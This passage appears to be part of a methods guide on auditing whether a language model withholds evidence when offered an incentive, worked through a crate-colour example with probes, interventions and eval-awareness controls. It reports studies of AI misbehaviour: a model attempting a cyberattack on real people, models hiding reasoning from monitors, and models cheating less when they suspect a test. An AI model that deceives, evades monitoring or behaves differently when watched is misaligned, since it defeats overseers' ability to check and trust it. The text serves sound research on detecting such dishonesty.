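With both sources intact, "red" is the more probable answer with or without the bonus, so an auditor who recorded only the most probable answer would find no effect. With a garbled note, a shift of the same size moves the log-odds from −1.0 to 0.3 and changes the most probable answer from "green" to "red". The garbled-note condition is better for studying dishonesty because the model gave a fairly clear answer before it had a reason to change it.

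Real effects may be much smaller. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied five models' own preferences between entities and found that all five gave donation advice that matched them. But on a question-answering test, only two models were significantly more accurate for the entities they preferred, by less than one percentage point, and a third showed the opposite pattern. An auditor who counts sampled answers needs about 40 per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 55% to 82% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a one-point rise would take about 39,000. Using log-odds instead of counts can reduce these numbers.

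### Asking about each source and looking inside

The auditor then asks what colour the crate is in the photograph and what colour the note gives. Each question goes to a fresh copy of the conversation, with the bonus still on offer. Suppose the model answers "green" to the photograph question 94% of the time, as often as it did when it saw only the photograph. Then neither the note nor the wish has stopped it from reading the picture. To check whether the model has kept more than a combined total, the auditor can use the odd-one-out design with pairs of sources whose weighted evidence adds up to the same total, such as 2.0 and −3.0 against 1.0 and −1.5.

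A model's correct answer to a separate question doesn't show that the information guided its original answer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people outside its test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). In simulations of the incident, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

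The auditor next trains a linear probe to read the photographed colour from the model's hidden states. Conflict trials can't be used for training because their notes always name the other colour, so a probe could read the note and reverse it. The auditor should instead train the probe on crates whose notes are right half the time, then test it on conflict trials with the bonus on offer. A classifier that reads only the text should then do no better than chance in training. The auditor should also keep all versions of a crate on the same side of the training-test split, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their film clips, so that the probe can't succeed by recognising a particular crate.

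The auditor also needs an intervention that doesn't supply the colour, to test whether the model could have used it. One option is to take other crates, with equal numbers of red and green bonuses, and calculate the average difference between the model's hidden states when a bonus is on offer and when the prompt contains the neutral sentence about a bonus card. The auditor then subtracts this difference from the hidden states while the model answers about a new crate. If the answer falls from 1.5 to 0.5, the intervention has removed 1.0 of the 1.3 excess, or 77%.

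That fall could also happen if the intervention favoured "green" regardless of the bonus. To check for this, the auditor can repeat the subtraction with the bonus on "green", where it should move the answer towards "red", and with no bonus, where it should change little. A random change of the same size provides a further control. If the subtraction has no effect, the auditor learns little, because the wish may influence the answer in a way that subtraction can't remove.

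### What each pattern of results would show

| Pattern | Main findings | Conclusion permitted | Rival explanation left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source never read | The photograph alone gives almost no evidence, and probes do no better than chance | The auditor has no evidence that the model held the colour | The prompt may have hidden an ability to read it, or the probe may have missed it |
| Lost in combination | The model reads the photograph alone but can't report it when the note is present, and can't tell apart pairs with equal weighted evidence | The photograph can affect the answer without being available for a separate report | The colour may still be in the hidden states, but the model may fail to select it |
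| Outweighed | The model reports the photograph correctly, the fitted weights predict its answers, and the wish changes nothing | The answer follows from the model's usual way of combining sources | Training may have rewarded agreement with text, an incentive that is present on every trial |
| Withheld only under incentive | The model still reports the photograph correctly, but its answer follows the bonus in both directions, and removing the influence of the wish restores the answer | The wish changed the answer while the model still held evidence against it | The wish may have changed the model's estimate as well as its report, or the model may have taken it as an instruction |

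The last pattern comes closest to dishonesty. To test the rival explanations, the auditor can ask for a private best estimate while the bonus is still on offer, and repeat the audit with an instruction to ignore the bonus. If the private estimate also moves to "red", the bonus may have changed the model's belief as well as its report.

Patterns can also occur together. In this example, the model's bias towards the note cancels out the photograph's stronger evidence, and the wish adds a further 1.3.

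### Forced choices and free answers

If the model can only answer "red" or "green", it can't give what may be the most honest answer, that the photograph shows green and the note says red. The auditor should therefore also collect free-form answers and count how many mention the disagreement.

Log-odds close to zero are also worse at predicting what a model will choose after reasoning freely. Barua and colleagues found that log-odds matched those choices 82% to 94% of the time in the third of cases with the strongest preferences, but only 63% to 69% of the time in the third with the weakest. An average of 0.2 probably includes many weak preferences.

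The order of the options can matter too. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the last two options always let the model reject the question. When the researchers shuffled the options, Qwen3-Omni went from rejecting 73% of false visual details to rejecting 44%. An auditor who uses multiple choice should swap the positions of "red" and "green".

### Small and blatant conflicts

A model may treat a blatant conflict differently from a subtle one, so weights fitted to one kind may not apply to the other. *Task Matters* (2025) varies how blatant the conflict is by giving models passages that agree with what they believe, contradict it plausibly or contradict it implausibly. For a model that believes boulders from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity made them. With the crates, the note could say "orange" or "transparent" instead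 of "red".

How the auditor creates the conflict also matters. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) criticises the common method of swapping one name for another and leaving the rest of the passage unchanged, because it produces shallow contradictions. If the note describes the crate as "red" and later as the colour of grass, the model has good reason to doubt the note. Some statements that appear to conflict can also both be true, as when one diagnosis is a syndrome and another is the specific infection causing it. An auditor would therefore have to exclude a note that called a green crate "dark".

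### Reasoning before the answer

If a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of its final word depends mostly on what it has just written. A model that has concluded "so the crate is red" will give "red" a probability near 100%, however close the decision was. The auditor can instead sample many complete responses and count the answers. With 100 samples and 82 answers of "red", the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.26, which is small enough to detect an excess of 1.3 but not one of 0.2.

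A model's written reasoning may also leave out what decided its answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tested how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed problems of at most about 6 minutes. Weighing two sources and a bonus is far easier, so the photograph or the bonus may have affected the answer even if the reasoning never mentions it.

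In the same tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's technical report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

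### Closed models

Auditors usually can't read or change the hidden states of commercial models, and often can't see the probabilities of particular words. For example, Nguyen and colleagues could test Gemini 3.1 Pro only on its answers. An auditor can still measure the prior, vary the sources, fit the weights, add the wish and ask about each source, using sampled answers instead of log-odds.

Sampling works poorly when a model nearly always gives the same answer. If all 100 sampled answers are "red", the true log-odds could be anything above about 3.5. The auditor should degrade the stronger source until the answers are mixed.

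A behavioural audit can show that the wish changed the answer and that the model could still read the photograph when asked, but not whether the photographed colour was represented inside the model while it gave its original answer. An auditor therefore needs the developer's help to claim that a closed model withheld evidence, rather than just that it would have answered differently without the bonus.

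### Models that suspect a test

A scenario with a numbered crate, a contradictory note and a bonus decided by a coin toss looks like an experiment, and recent models are likely to notice. In one test in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

This rate doesn't show how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. cheema uses the term evaluation invariance for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Direct interventions suggest that some models lack this invariance. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

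Telling a model about the test is an easier control, but its effect varies between models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from a few days' work on one task.

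By contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. Since peralice's line also hinted at the objective, both results make sense if models respond to what they think a test is measuring.

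The crate audit should therefore have at least three versions: one that doesn't mention a test, one that mentions a test but not its purpose, and one that says the test measures whether answers follow the evidence. If the excess is 1.3 in the first two and 0.2 in the third, the model can resist the wish when told what the test measures. The excess in ordinary use may still differ from 1.3, in a direction that is hard to predict. Hobbhahn's result suggests that tests make models look better than they are, but all six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use.

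Comparing artificial conflicts with natural ones would help. *Accurate but Not Humble* finds natural conflicts by asking a model questions without tools, asking whether it stands by each answer, and keeping the questions it answers confidently but wrongly. The conflict arises when the model looks up the facts, so nobody has to write a false passage. For comparison, the paper also keeps questions the model answers confidently and correctly, and others on which it has no firm answer. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also reduces signs that the model is being tested, by starting from real conversations with identifying details removed.

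For the crates, an auditor could collect real delivery notes in which a clerk recorded the wrong colour. Clerks probably confuse red with orange more often than with green, so the auditor would have to match real and artificial cases by the measured strength of each source. If the weights of 1.2 and 0.8 also predict the model's answers in the real cases, and a wish adds about 1.3 in both kinds of case, the artificial setup is unlikely to explain the result.

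Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation, partly because Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. Their advice applies less to invented crates, because a model that suspects the crates are invented is right, and a false answer about them misleads nobody. An excess of 1.3 would be more worrying if the delivery notes were real and a user relied on the answer.
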